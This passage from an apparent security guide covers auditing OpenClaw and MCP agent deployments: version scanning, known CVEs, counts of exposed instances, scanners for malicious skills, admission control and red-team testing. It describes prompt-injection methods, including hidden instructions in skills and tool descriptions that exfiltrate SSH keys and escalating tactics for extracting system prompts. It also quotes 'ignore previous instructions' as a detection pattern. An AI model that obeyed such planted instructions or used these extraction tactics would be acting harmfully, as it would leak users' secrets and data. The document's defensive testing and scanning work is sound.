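| 2026.9.6-1 | Before 2026.9.6 | Semantic versioning | Affected | Unaffected |
| 2026.9.6 | Before 2026.9.6-1 | Semantic versioning | Unaffected | Affected |

A false alarm about 2026.9.6-1 wastes some time. A missed alert is worse, because an operator who has skipped that correction isn't warned about the flaw it fixes. Scans can also miss old betas, because the standard version library for npm, the package system that distributes OpenClaw, by default excludes prereleases from any range that doesn't mention one.

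A release's repository tag and package version can also differ. OpenClaw Watch's *OpenClaw 2026.3.13-1 release* describes a release whose repository tag ended in `-1` while the npm package version stayed at 2026.3.13. A scanner that reads repository tags would therefore report a different version of the same software than one that reads packages.

OpenClaw also maintains an older line of releases for cautious users, with version numbers ending in 33 or higher. If its developers fixed a flaw in both 2026.9.2 and the older line's 2026.8.34, a rule that flags everything before 2026.9.2 would also flag the fixed 2026.8.34, so the advisory needs a separate range for each line. Operators also can't reliably tell a release's age from its number, because the last part, which was the day of the month according to OpenClaw's earlier policy, now only counts releases within the month.

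AI-Infra-Guard can miss flaws because of how it converts version strings. It treats the tag `latest` as higher than any version, so a server that reports `latest` never matches a rule that flags versions before a given release, even if its owner installed it a year ago. It also converts the release candidate 1.0.0rc1 to 1.0.0, so it would miss a flaw in the candidate that the developers fixed before the final release.

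### A flaw that reaches local-only gateways

CVE-2026-25253, probably the best-known flaw in OpenClaw, affects versions before 2026.1.29. The control panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address without asking the owner, and sent the owner's stored token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that an attacker who got someone to click a crafted link could collect the token, connect to that person's gateway, loosen its sandbox and tool settings, and run commands on the machine.

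The attack worked even if the gateway listened only on loopback, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection. It bypassed two of the main protections in the hardened baseline, loopback and a token. MITRE (2026), in a review of OpenClaw incidents, adds that the attacker could turn off the prompts that ask the user to confirm a command, and that the whole attack took milliseconds after the click.

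MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8. An attacker needs no account and little skill, but the victim has to open the attacker's link. On 3 February, CISA added its assessment that a proof of concept existed, that attackers couldn't fully automate the attack, and that a successful attack gave them total control. Updating doesn't invalidate a stolen token, so an operator who may have clicked such a link should also replace the token.

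Public databases list the flaw under different names. MITRE and GitLab use `clawdbot`, the platform's original name, while Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) uses `openclaw`. *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), from Spain's national cyber security institute (INCIBE), also uses `openclaw` in the standard product name that many scanners match. A scanner that looks for only one name could miss an installation recorded under the other.

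The version limits also differ. Snyk lists 2026.1.29-beta.1 as the first fixed version, while MITRE's limit is 2026.1.29. Semantic versioning places the beta before 2026.1.29, so scanners using different databases could disagree about whether an installation of the beta is vulnerable. MITRE's record also labels the version scheme "custom", so each scanner's developers have to work out how to order the versions.

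### Sandbox flaws and an exploited flaw in Langflow

In May, the data security company Cyera published *Claw Chain* (2026), an account of four OpenClaw flaws it had reported to the developers in April. Two let a process inside OpenShell, one of the sandbox systems OpenClaw supports, read or write files outside the sandbox. The third let commands that looked harmless reveal passwords and keys, and the fourth let a local program claim the owner's privileges. The flaws' CVSS scores range from 7.7 to 9.6.

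An attacker first needs a foothold inside the sandbox, for example through prompt injection or a malicious plugin. They could then combine the flaws to steal credentials, take control of the gateway and install a back door on the host. CVSS scores each flaw separately, so a team that fixes only the critical one would leave much of this attack chain in place.

Cyera tells operators to install the 23 April fixes, while The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* lists the fixed version as 2026.4.22. A scanner needs the version number because it can't check an installed package against a date.

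Operators need both a configuration check and a version scan. A configuration check would have passed these gateways because the sandbox was on. A version scan would have flagged them, but it would also have flagged gateways that use Docker containers instead of OpenShell, where the two file flaws presumably don't apply. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorted 470 OpenClaw advisories from 31 January to 15 April by the part of the system they affected, and 39 concerned the container boundary. According to the study, OpenClaw never enforced isolation itself, so a container's protection depended entirely on how the operator had configured the container software.

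Attackers have exploited flaws in another platform, Langflow, a visual editor for building agents. Langflow users can publish a workflow that anyone can run without logging in. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017* reports that the web address for this feature also accepted code from visitors and ran it without a sandbox. Unlike CVE-2026-25253, this flaw required no click from anyone. CISA added it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 25 March 2026, according to the copy of the entry in GCVE, a public vulnerability database. Langflow 1.9.0 fixed it.

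Operators who moved to 1.9.0 in the spring soon had to update again. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in August CISA listed another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, which affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 and also lets attackers run code without logging in. A scanner that sorts versions as text would place 1.9.0 after 1.10.0, outside the affected range, and wrongly clear the operators who had installed the earlier fix.

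### Scans from outside, on the host and from a component list

An operator can scan from outside the network, log in to each machine and inspect it, or compare a software bill of materials with a vulnerability database. CVE-2026-25253 is a useful test of the three methods because it affects gateways whether or not they are exposed.

An external scan shows what an attacker on the internet would see and needs no access to the machine. It can find a public OpenClaw control panel that nobody in the organisation knew about. It can't find a gateway that listens only on loopback, though that gateway may be just as vulnerable to a crafted link. It can also miss public gateways if it checks only the default port, 18789. Of the 17,470 control panels Hunt.io found, only 47.3% were on that port, and most of the rest were on the standard web ports, 80 and 443.

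Organisations usually scan only the addresses they have registered. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) warns that such a scan won't find an agent that an employee runs on a personal cloud account, even if the agent holds work credentials. It also points out that closing a gateway's port hides it from the scan without changing what the agent can do.

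A scan that logs in to the host can find the loopback gateway, read its exact version and check its settings. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes a product that finds the OpenClaw npm package on a company's managed computers. The product can't inspect computers the company doesn't manage, and a search for npm packages may miss a copy built from source code. A host scan can also be wrong just after an update, because the scanner may read the new version from the disk while a gateway that nobody has restarted is still running the old code.

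A dependency scan of the component list is the quickest way to find a known flaw in a shared library. OpenClaw publishes an archive with each release that lists the exact versions of its npm dependencies. Some entries leave out related OpenClaw packages from the same release, and OpenClaw tells people who repackage the software to reject these incomplete entries. An npm list also can't cover the operating system packages in a container image, which need their own list. A component list doesn't show whether anyone is running the software or with which settings.

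Installing the newest OpenClaw release may not clear every dependency finding. Known malware in a dependency stops a release, but a security advisory never delays one, and the repair comes in a later version. This policy is defensible because OpenClaw has so many flaws of its own, and waiting for every library to be repaired would delay fixes for them too. But an organisation that blocks any software with a known flawed dependency may be unable to install an urgent OpenClaw update.

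All three methods also depend on the vulnerability database they use. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that uses OpenClaw as its example, found that public trackers listed more than 100 OpenClaw advisories but just over ten published CVEs five months after the platform became popular. Its advisory count is much lower than the 602 in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, probably because trackers use different rules for what to include. By either count, a scanner that looks up only CVEs would miss many advisories, so operators should check that their scanner also reads the advisories OpenClaw publishes on GitHub.

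Yang and colleagues wrote in June that mainstream databases largely lacked entries for AI components. That gap has since narrowed, at least for OpenClaw. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* lists detection plugins for its scanners, and CrowdStrike can also find a company's exposed OpenClaw services from outside. GitLab and Snyk cover CVE-2026-25253 in their dependency scans. Coverage of other platforms is harder to judge. Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-33017)* warns customers about the exploited Langflow flaw, but the warning doesn't show whether a scanner can detect it. The surest way to check is to install an old, vulnerable version on an isolated machine and see whether the scanner reports it.

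### Counts of exposed OpenClaw instances

The best-known counts of OpenClaw instances on the public internet range from about 40,000 to 245,000. They differ partly because the surveys used different fingerprints, ports and units, and partly because the number of instances grew quickly. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet scanning company Censys, reports a rise from around 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week in late January.

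The company SecurityScorecard ran the most widely reported survey. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 instances found in the first 24 hours of scanning. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, a search by page title found 24,034, and a later search by icon raised the total to 40,214. Some of that increase must be due to the better search method and some to new installations, but the figures don't separate the two. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the instances shared 28,663 IP addresses, so counting addresses instead of instances lowers the total by more than a quarter.

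| Source | Date in 2026 | Basis of the count | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Two older page titles | 21,639 |
| Hunt.io | 3 February | Three page titles, any port | 17,590 |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on SecurityScorecard's survey | February | Instances, mainly by icon | 40,214 |
| CyberDesserts, on SecurityScorecard's survey | Later in February | Instances at the peak | 135,000 |
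| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Censys results on four ports, recently confirmed | 63,070 |
| Cyera | May | Results from the search engine Shodan | About 65,000 |
| Cyera | May | Results from the search engine ZoomEye | About 180,000 |

The figure of 245,000 is the sum of two results that Cyera reports separately. Both search engines scan the same internet, so the sum double-counts any server that both found. If each result is accurate, the number of distinct servers they found is between 180,000, if ZoomEye found every server that Shodan did, and 245,000, if they found none in common. It is very unlikely that they found none in common.

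Hunt.io's title search found 17,590 instances on any port, while its search by response headers, limited to two OpenClaw ports, found 8,260. The second figure is almost exactly the number of control panels on the default port, so the port filter explains nearly all of the difference. A search by page content with the same filter found 6,801, perhaps because the list of known pages was incomplete.

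Even counts from the same search engine can differ widely. Claw Times reports that Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks checked Censys during an interview in March and found almost half a million instances, about eight times as many as CyberDesserts found on Censys that month. CyberDesserts searched four ports and counted only servers that had answered since 30 March. Maor's query isn't public. Judging by Hunt.io's data, the port limit might account for a factor of two, and old records or duplicate entries could account for some of the rest. The highest count, 605,904, comes from a public list described in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, a page by fanweixiao that also promotes an agent hosting service.

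These differences make trends hard to establish. CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 instances with its own count of 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks. The two companies scanned in different ways, which could explain much of that fall. Maor's checks suggest that exposure rose, from 230,000 instances one week to nearly 500,000 the next. Establishing a trend would require repeated counts with the same published query.

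An exposed instance isn't necessarily open to attack. Penligent, a security company, distinguishes between gateways that are reachable from the internet, gateways with weak or missing logins, and gateways with a known flaw. Most of the instances that Censys found still required a token. SecurityScorecard judged 12,812 of its instances open to remote code execution, which would let an attacker run commands on the machine. That is 32% of the 40,214 instances or 45% of the 28,663 addresses. SecurityScorecard reported 35.4% in its own article, which matches a later snapshot cited by Penligent, in which 15,200 of 42,900 addresses were vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine reported 63%, which can't be derived from any of the published totals.

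*ASTELD* reports more than 15,000 directly exploitable instances alongside a total of more than 500,000, which would mean that only about 3% are directly exploitable. The smaller number appears to be SecurityScorecard's from February, and the larger one Maor's from March. If so, the 3% isn't a meaningful rate, because the two counts come from different sources and months.

The 12,812 figure could also be too low. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a critical review in an online guide to OpenClaw, notes that 78% of the surveyed instances still carried one of the platform's two earlier names, and argues that these versions came before the January fixes. If so, about 31,000 instances predated the fixes. The review also disputes SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces by default, since only the Docker setup did.

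A stranger couldn't necessarily take over all 12,812 of the systems described as "open to remote code execution" at will. CVE-2026-25253, one of the three flaws that Techzine lists from the survey, works only if the owner opens a crafted link. But it doesn't require the gateway to be on the internet, so it also put at risk everyone who ran an old version on loopback, and no internet survey can count them.

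## Scanning the tools and skills that agents load

Vulnerability catalogues are little help with skills, because a skill can be dangerous without containing any faulty code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that tells the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys and include them in its response. The keys leak because the agent follows the instruction and has permission to read the files, so there is no flawed version to look up and no suspicious program to inspect.

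A tool description can have the same effect. An MCP server sends the agent each tool's name, inputs and plain-language description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. Yang and colleagues point out that the model treats this text as trusted context. An attacker who controls the description can therefore steer the agent even if the tool's code works correctly.

### Poisoned descriptions, name collisions and silent changes

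A poisoned description contains instructions for the agent that the user is unlikely to see. Liu and colleagues give the example of an invented skill for writing documentation. Its Markdown file has a comment, invisible on the formatted page, with instructions for the agent to send the project's files to an outside address without mentioning it. Of 1,218 skills they sorted by purpose, 31 had hidden instructions, though they deliberately included extra examples of rare problems in the sample. A poisoned description can also change how an agent uses another server's tools, as in the WhatsApp attack that the NSA describes.

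Tool names can collide because some MCP software looks up a tool by name alone, in a public registry or on the local machine. According to the NSA, many clients can't specify exactly which tool to use. If an attacker's server and a legitimate server both offer a `send_message` tool, the agent may send a private reply through the attacker's.

Excessive permissions make any of these attacks worse. In the same sample, 94 skills requested far more access than their stated purpose required. Users tend to approve a skill as a whole, based on its stated purpose. Liu and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill called "GIF Creator", supposedly for converting images, downloaded and ran ransomware.

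A component can also change after someone has approved it. The NSA warns that an approved MCP server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without further approval, and that users often don't know this has happened. Skills carry a similar risk if an attacker takes over the author's account and publishes an update.

### Pattern rules and data-flow analysis

The simplest scanners search a component's files for suspicious text. SkillScan, which Liu and colleagues built, looks for code that downloads a script and runs it immediately, code that decodes hidden text and runs it, and `os.environ`, which reads a program's environment variables. It also searches instructions for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". These rules are fast and always give the same result for the same file.

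The patterns also raise many false alarms, because ordinary programs read environment variables to find their settings. In a test on 200 skills that two researchers labelled by hand, about 71% of the skills flagged by the patterns alone really had a problem (precision), and the patterns caught about 91% of the skills that had one (recall). An attacker can evade the patterns by assembling a web address from several pieces, so that the full address never appears in the file.

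Data-flow analysis traces a value through a program from where it enters to where it could do damage. If an MCP server inserts a file name from the agent into a shell command, an attacker who influences the file name may be able to add a second command. A pattern rule would flag every shell command in the server, but data-flow analysis can flag this one and ignore a command that never changes.

This method only works on code, and 88.5% of the 31,132 skills that Liu and colleagues analysed contained no scripts. It also can't trace an attack that passes through the agent. If a skill tells the agent to read a key with one tool and send it with another, no code connects the two steps.

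### Review against written criteria

A language model can read a component's code and instructions and judge whether they fit the component's stated purpose. AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's scanner for agent systems, checks MCP servers and skills this way. Yang and colleagues wrote ten criteria for MCP servers, covering problems such as poisoned descriptions, confusing tool names, stolen credentials and command injection. Each criterion defines the problem, lists the signs of it in code, and explains when not to report it. These exclusions take up much of the text because the model's main error is reporting too much.

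If the source code is available, the model first gets an overview of the project, then looks for flaws, and finally reviews its findings to remove false alarms. At each stage it can open and search files, so it can trace a suspected flaw from one file to another. When the conversation gets long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary.

Under the criteria, the model should report only flaws that an attacker can trigger over a network, and discard or downgrade those that require access to the machine. This removes a lot of noise. But an agent can run local programs, so an attacker's text may reach a command line that the attacker can't access directly. Operators who give an agent a shell should probably relax this rule.

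If the server is remote and its code isn't available, the scanner lists the tools, reads their descriptions and calls them with test inputs. It then judges only the responses, because it wrote the requests itself. If it attempts SQL injection, a response with the contents of a database shows that the server is vulnerable, but a response that merely repeats the test input doesn't.

Scanning a skill mainly means checking whether its files do what the skill claims. The scanner first indexes the package and searches for clues, such as code that reads the `.ssh` folder. The model then opens the relevant files, decodes any hidden text and compares the behaviour with the description. Reading a `.env` file, which often contains passwords, is normal for a tool that manages settings but suspicious for one that resizes images. The model classifies each skill as normal, suspicious or malicious. The "suspicious"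 category is useful because the author's intent is often unclear.

### Hostile text in the files under review

A scanner that reads a malicious skill is exposed to prompt injection. For example, the skill could include text claiming that the audit is complete and found nothing. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to treat everything it reads as data, never to drop a finding because of statements in a file, and to watch for encoded or invisible text. The harness also limits what a hijacked model could do. Text from a file can't add tasks or end the scan by itself, and the file-reading tool can't open anything outside the package.

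The limits in the harness are the more dependable part, but they can't stop the scanner from reporting a malicious file as harmless if hostile text misleads the model. The MCP scanner also gives its model a shell, mainly for searching files, and Yang and colleagues describe the folder restriction only for the file-reading tool. It therefore makes sense to run the scanner in a sandbox that holds no credentials and can connect only to the model service.

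### Running a component in isolation

AI-Infra-Guard never runs the skills it reviews. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a scanner that runs skills in an artificial environment and observes the effects. The scanner then disables the skill to see whether the effects disappear, and checks whether the advertised task needs them. For example, if an agent opens a dummy SSH key only when a spreadsheet-formatting skill is active, the skill caused the access, which formatting a spreadsheet doesn't require.

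The comparison helps with skills that legitimately need powerful access, such as a backup tool that reads every file. *SkillSentry* reports that, in one benchmark, scanners based on language models or agents wrongly flagged 43% to 54% of the harmless skills of this kind. However, running a skill takes longer than reading it, and a skill that waits for a certain date or file may do nothing during the test. Delayed code also caused some of the misses in Liu and colleagues' study.

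### Accuracy on labelled skills

Liu and colleagues used pattern rules and a set of ready-made text classifiers to pick out candidates, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, then reviewed. Of the 200 skills labelled by hand, 63 had a vulnerability. The scanner found 52 of them and raised 8 false alarms, for a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. Adding the model raised precision by about 15 percentage points and lowered recall by about 9. Half of the false alarms were security tools that need sensitive access to work.

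The labels are less certain than the percentages suggest, because the two researchers at first disagreed about 34 of the 200 skills. Some of the model's verdicts also changed across repeated runs and reworded prompts.

Two later benchmarks each ran several scanners on one set of skills, with much worse results. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public collections and tested three scanners on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The table gives their results in that order.

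| Scanner | Test skills (malicious / harmless) | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, serious alerts only | 839 / 545 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 839 / 545 | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 839 / 545 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Cisco | 80 / 60 | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco with a language model | 80 / 60 | 85% | 67% |
| YARA | 80 / 60 | 91% | 82% |
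| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 80 / 60 | 33% | 28% |

Cisco's scanner found 2.5% of malicious skills in one test and 91% in the other. Wang and colleagues counted only its high and critical alerts and gave it each skill's main instruction file without the accompanying scripts. The two tests also used different skills, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributed to the gap. An operator who turns down a scanner's sensitivity to get fewer alerts could see a similar drop in detection.

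The number of alerts is also a poor guide to whether a skill is malicious. YARA, a general pattern-matching tool for finding malware, raised an average of 106 alerts on each harmless skill and 60 on each malicious one. In the same test, adding a language model to Cisco's scanner made it worse on both measures, although doing so had raised precision in Liu and colleagues' study. Whether adding a model helps seems to depend heavily on the model's instructions and on how the scanner uses its output.

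Benchmarks can also make a scanner look better than it is. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in malicious and harmless skills. When they split the skills at random into training and test sets, it flagged only 9.4% of the harmless ones. On collections left out of training, it still flagged 95.6% of the malicious skills, but also 62.4% of the harmless ones. Apparently, it had learned the writing style of the skills in its training collections and flagged harmless skills because they were written differently.

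### Disagreement and prevalence

Scanners disagree just as much on skills from public marketplaces. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from OpenClaw's marketplace. When a scanner flagged a skill, it was the only one to do so in 81.9% of cases, and all three agreed in 0.69%. *Context Matters* (2026) ran five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace and also found little overlap between their results.

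Some of this disagreement is reasonable. On ClawHub, most of the evidence against malicious skills came from malware in their code, while SkillSpector mainly looks for risky instructions. Running both kinds of scanner covers more attacks. Requiring both to agree before raising an alert would lose most of that benefit, but acting on every alert from either one means dealing with the false alarms of both.

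Prevalence figures vary widely too, mostly because they count different things. Liu and colleagues flagged 26.1% of the 31,132 skills they collected in December 2025 as having at least one vulnerability, but their definition includes careless practices such as unpinned dependencies. Only 5.2% had a pattern they considered a strong sign of malice, which isn't proof of intent. *Context Matters* counts a skill as malicious if any scanner flags it, which gives 19.29%. A dataset that Wang and colleagues include lists 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. The researchers behind it checked the malicious skills' behaviour, so 0.16% is a better estimate of confirmed malice, though they may have missed some.

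### False alarms when malicious skills are rare

If only 0.16% of skills are malicious, even a very accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms. Yang and colleagues tested AI-Infra-Guard's skill scanner with nine language models on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark that Tencent helped to create. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best combined score for precision and recall, finding 99.7% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagging 6.6% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came third, found 96.4% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

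Suppose a marketplace scans 10,000 skills, of which 16 are malicious and 9,984 are harmless. The table shows the expected results for each model, and for Cisco's scanner at the rates reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown*.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Infra-Guard with Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 662 | 98% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 120 | 89% |
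| Cisco, without a language model | 15 | 5,491 | 99.7% |

In general, if a share $p$ of skills is malicious, and the scanner has recall $r$ and flags a share $f$ of harmless skills, the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

With Gemini, the share of alerts that are correct is $0.9641 \times 0.0016 / (0.9641 \times 0.0016 + 0.012 \times 0.9984) \approx 0.11$. For half of the alerts to be correct, the scanner could flag only about one in 650 harmless skills.

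The benchmark's ranking is misleading for a marketplace like this. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first because about 70% of the test skills were harmful, so missed attacks counted heavily. When nearly all skills are harmless, Gemini finds almost as many malicious ones as Claude, with less than a fifth of the false alarms.

Gemini's 1.2% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The published rates for all nine models are consistent with a test of 390 harmful and 166 harmless skills. If so, Gemini raised only two false alarms, and its true rate could easily be two or three times as high. The share of malicious skills matters just as much. If 1.6% of skills were malicious instead of 0.16%, Gemini would find 154 malicious skills and raise 118 false alarms, so most alerts would be correct.

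False alarms are a much smaller problem for a company that wants to approve 50 skills. At these rates it can expect about one false alarm with Gemini or three with Claude Opus, and a person can read three skills in an afternoon. A marketplace would need to add a quick second check or limit automatic blocking to the clearest cases.

### Admission control

A scan applies only to the files the scanner read. Admission control ensures that the agent later loads those same files. When someone approves a component, the system records its source, exact version, hash, permissions and tool definitions. Each time the agent loads the component, the system compares it with that record. If anything differs, the system blocks the component until someone reviews the change and approves a new record.

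Hash checks are simple to test. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), Nathanson, Lee and colleagues changed one byte in one file of a language model, and their loader rejected the file because its hash no longer matched. The same check works for a skill or a downloaded MCP server.

For an MCP server, the record also needs a hash of the tool definitions, meaning every tool's name, description and inputs. In this example, with made-up values, an operator has approved a server that reads mail:

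| Recorded item | At approval | At load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | `registry.example/mail` | Same | Match |
| Version | 1.4.2 | 1.4.2 | Match |
| Package hash | `5e1b` | `5e1b` | Match |
| Mailbox permission | Read | Read | Match |
| Tool definitions hash | `c07d` | `91fa` | Block |

The package is the same, so the server has probably downloaded new descriptions from elsewhere. A check of the version and package hash would have missed the change. The system should repeat the comparison whenever the server sends a new list of tools, because the server in the WhatsApp attack switched its instructions after it was in use.

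About a quarter of public setups with MCP servers leave a package unpinned, so they aren't ready for such checks. Kapner and colleagues add that npm may reuse a cached copy, so a new version might not appear until someone clears the cache or sets up another computer. A skill that downloads a script each time it runs also avoids the hash check, because the script isn't part of the package. The sandbox's egress limits can block that download.

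A matching hash shows only that the component hasn't changed since approval, so a malicious skill that passed the first review will pass every later hash check. Frequent updates also create a lot of review work. If people approve them without reading the changes, admission control becomes another source of approval fatigue. Showing reviewers only what has changed since the last approved version, especially any new permissions, should help.

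### Remote servers behind a fixed description

Admission control is much weaker for a remote MCP server. The operator can record its address and tool definitions but can't hash the provider's code. The provider, or an attacker who has broken in, could make the `read_mail` tool copy every message to a third party without changing its name, description or inputs, so all the hashes would still match.

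The tool's results can also change. A search tool that returned ordinary text on Monday could return a prompt injection on Tuesday, and comparing results with a fixed record can't rule that out because results are supposed to vary. Repeated tests with harmless data may catch some changes, but a server could detect the tests or attack only certain customers.

The operator can instead limit what a changed server can do. For private data, the NSA recommends running the MCP server locally, where admission control can check the code. If that isn't possible, the baseline's narrow tokens and approval rules still limit the damage. None of this stops the provider from copying the mail it is allowed to read, so the operator still has to trust it with that mail.

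### The dispute over the official MCP software kits

A local MCP server can run code as soon as the client starts it. Developers usually build clients with the official MCP software kits, which start a local server by running a command from the client's configuration. In April 2026, OX Security called this a critical flaw in the protocol's design. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after running it.

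This is harmless if the developer has fixed the command in advance, but dangerous if someone else can influence the command, for example on a website that lets visitors add their own MCP servers. OX Security ran commands on six companies' live platforms this way. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could make the agent add an entry to its own MCP configuration file, and the editor then ran the new command without asking the user.

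OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists flaws in ten products, nine of them rated critical. Three had a patch when the list appeared. The company also estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, though it sells a product that detects the problem. The 150 million downloads in the title are a poor measure of risk, because one installation can account for many downloads and most programs may never pass outside input to the command.

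OX Security wanted the kits to accept only commands from a fixed list, or at least to make developers set an option with "unsafe" in its name before running any other command. It had raised the issue several times since November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026). Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the design. According to OX Security, Anthropic said that the current behaviour is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking any input they pass to it. The only word from Anthropic on the record is "expected", according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

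The MCP project, which Anthropic donated to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, defends the same boundary in its documentation. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* argues that a malicious local server can run any code because the client has started it. The policy adds that this way of connecting to a server "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys it. The security firm Cantina notes that the project's guidance also asks for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing when a user sets up a local server.

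Anthropic is right that a kit for starting programs has to run commands, and a filter might not make that safe. OX Security's own tests support this. The agent platform Flowise allowed only certain programs and removed special characters, but OX Security got around both checks by using an option of a permitted program. A list of allowed programs would therefore be weak protection unless it also specified each program's arguments.

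OX Security has the better case on warnings. The same mistake appeared in many independent products, which suggests that developers didn't realise how dangerous the setting was. An option with an alarming name would be easy to add, and developers would notice it and code scanners would flag it, though it wouldn't stop an attacker.

Operators can protect themselves without waiting for either side. They can keep the MCP configuration where the agent can't edit it, run local servers in a sandbox, and let users choose only from complete, pre-approved commands. In code they write themselves, they can use data-flow analysis to check whether outside input reaches the function that starts a server.

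A listing in an MCP directory is not evidence that anyone has reviewed the server. The bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that when OX Security submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories, nine published it without a security review and only GitHub rejected it.

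## Attack tests and risk assessment

Even if an agent passes the configuration audit, version scan and skill scan, an attacker may still be able to make it forward a password reset email to a stranger, because the attack uses only working software and permitted actions. An operator has to run test attacks on the agent to find out how likely this is.

### Designing a test

The operator can derive the scenarios from what the agent can read and do. The mail agent reads messages from strangers and sends WhatsApp messages, so an obvious scenario is an email with instructions to forward something private. If the agent has no shell, elaborate attempts to run commands are a waste of money, but one simple attempt is a cheap way to confirm that the shell is off.

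AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's scanner, has a module that tests running agents by conversing with them. Yang and colleagues gave its testing agent one tool, which sends a message to the target and returns the reply. The testing agent first profiles what the target can do. Four workers then attack in parallel: one tries to extract secrets, one to misuse the target's tools, one to hide instructions in content that the target has to process, and one to reach other users' data. If the target lacks the capability an attack needs, the worker sends at most one light probe and stops.

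Each worker starts with a mild request and escalates only after a refusal. To get the target's standing instructions, a worker asks for them outright, then poses as an auditor, then asks for them in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Once it confirms one such leak, it stops looking for others. The final report includes the number of messages exchanged, since hosted agents cost money to query.

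The best evidence that an attack succeeded is something the tester planted. In one test of tool abuse, the worker gets the target to fetch a web page containing a known token, and counts a success only if the token appears in the reply. In the hidden-instruction test, a document tells the target to end its reply with `INDIRECT_SUCCESS`. Yang and colleagues consider the evidence weakest for access to other users' data, because someone has to judge whether the reply reveals anything it shouldn't. A model asked for "all users' orders" might also invent some.

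An operator who controls the system can remove most of that doubt by adding a dummy customer with a unique order number and searching for that number. The same method works for passwords and keys, because a key the agent invents may look real but won't match a planted one. Each hiding place should have its own dummy secret so that the operator can tell where the agent found a leaked one, and the search should cover encoded forms such as base64.

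Conversation alone isn't enough to test the mail agent, however. AI-Infra-Guard puts the hostile document inside a chat message, but a real attack would arrive through the mail tool, and the model may treat the two sources differently. It is better to put the hostile email in a test mailbox and ask the agent to check for urgent mail. The tester also has to check the mailbox to see whether the agent marked the message as read, and the gateway's log to see whether it sent anything, because the agent's summary looks ordinary even when the urgent-email attack succeeds.

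Testers can reasonably stop after one success if they only want to find weaknesses quickly, but to measure how often an attack works, they have to repeat the same scenario many times, restoring the mailbox, files and memory before each run. Saved scenarios make this easier. SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project* (2026) introduces a tool for defining them from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.

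The operator should decide what counts as a failure before seeing the results. One leaked dummy password should probably fail the whole test. An agent that adds `INDIRECT_SUCCESS` to a summary has followed a stranger's instruction but harmed nobody, so the operator might tolerate a low rate of such responses and investigate a higher one.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the operator runs the password-reset scenario 60 times and the agent never sends the dummy code. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of 60 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that the test hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence:

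$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

A handy approximation for $n$ attempts without a success is $3/n$, which here gives 5%.

A real attacker may also have many attempts. At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is $1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$. Yet a test of 60 attempts on the same agent would find no successful attacks about 30% of the time. If an operator reruns the test each time it fails, the chance of getting a run with no successful attacks within four runs is about 76%.

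The table shows what an attacker could achieve if the true rate were as high as each clean test allows.

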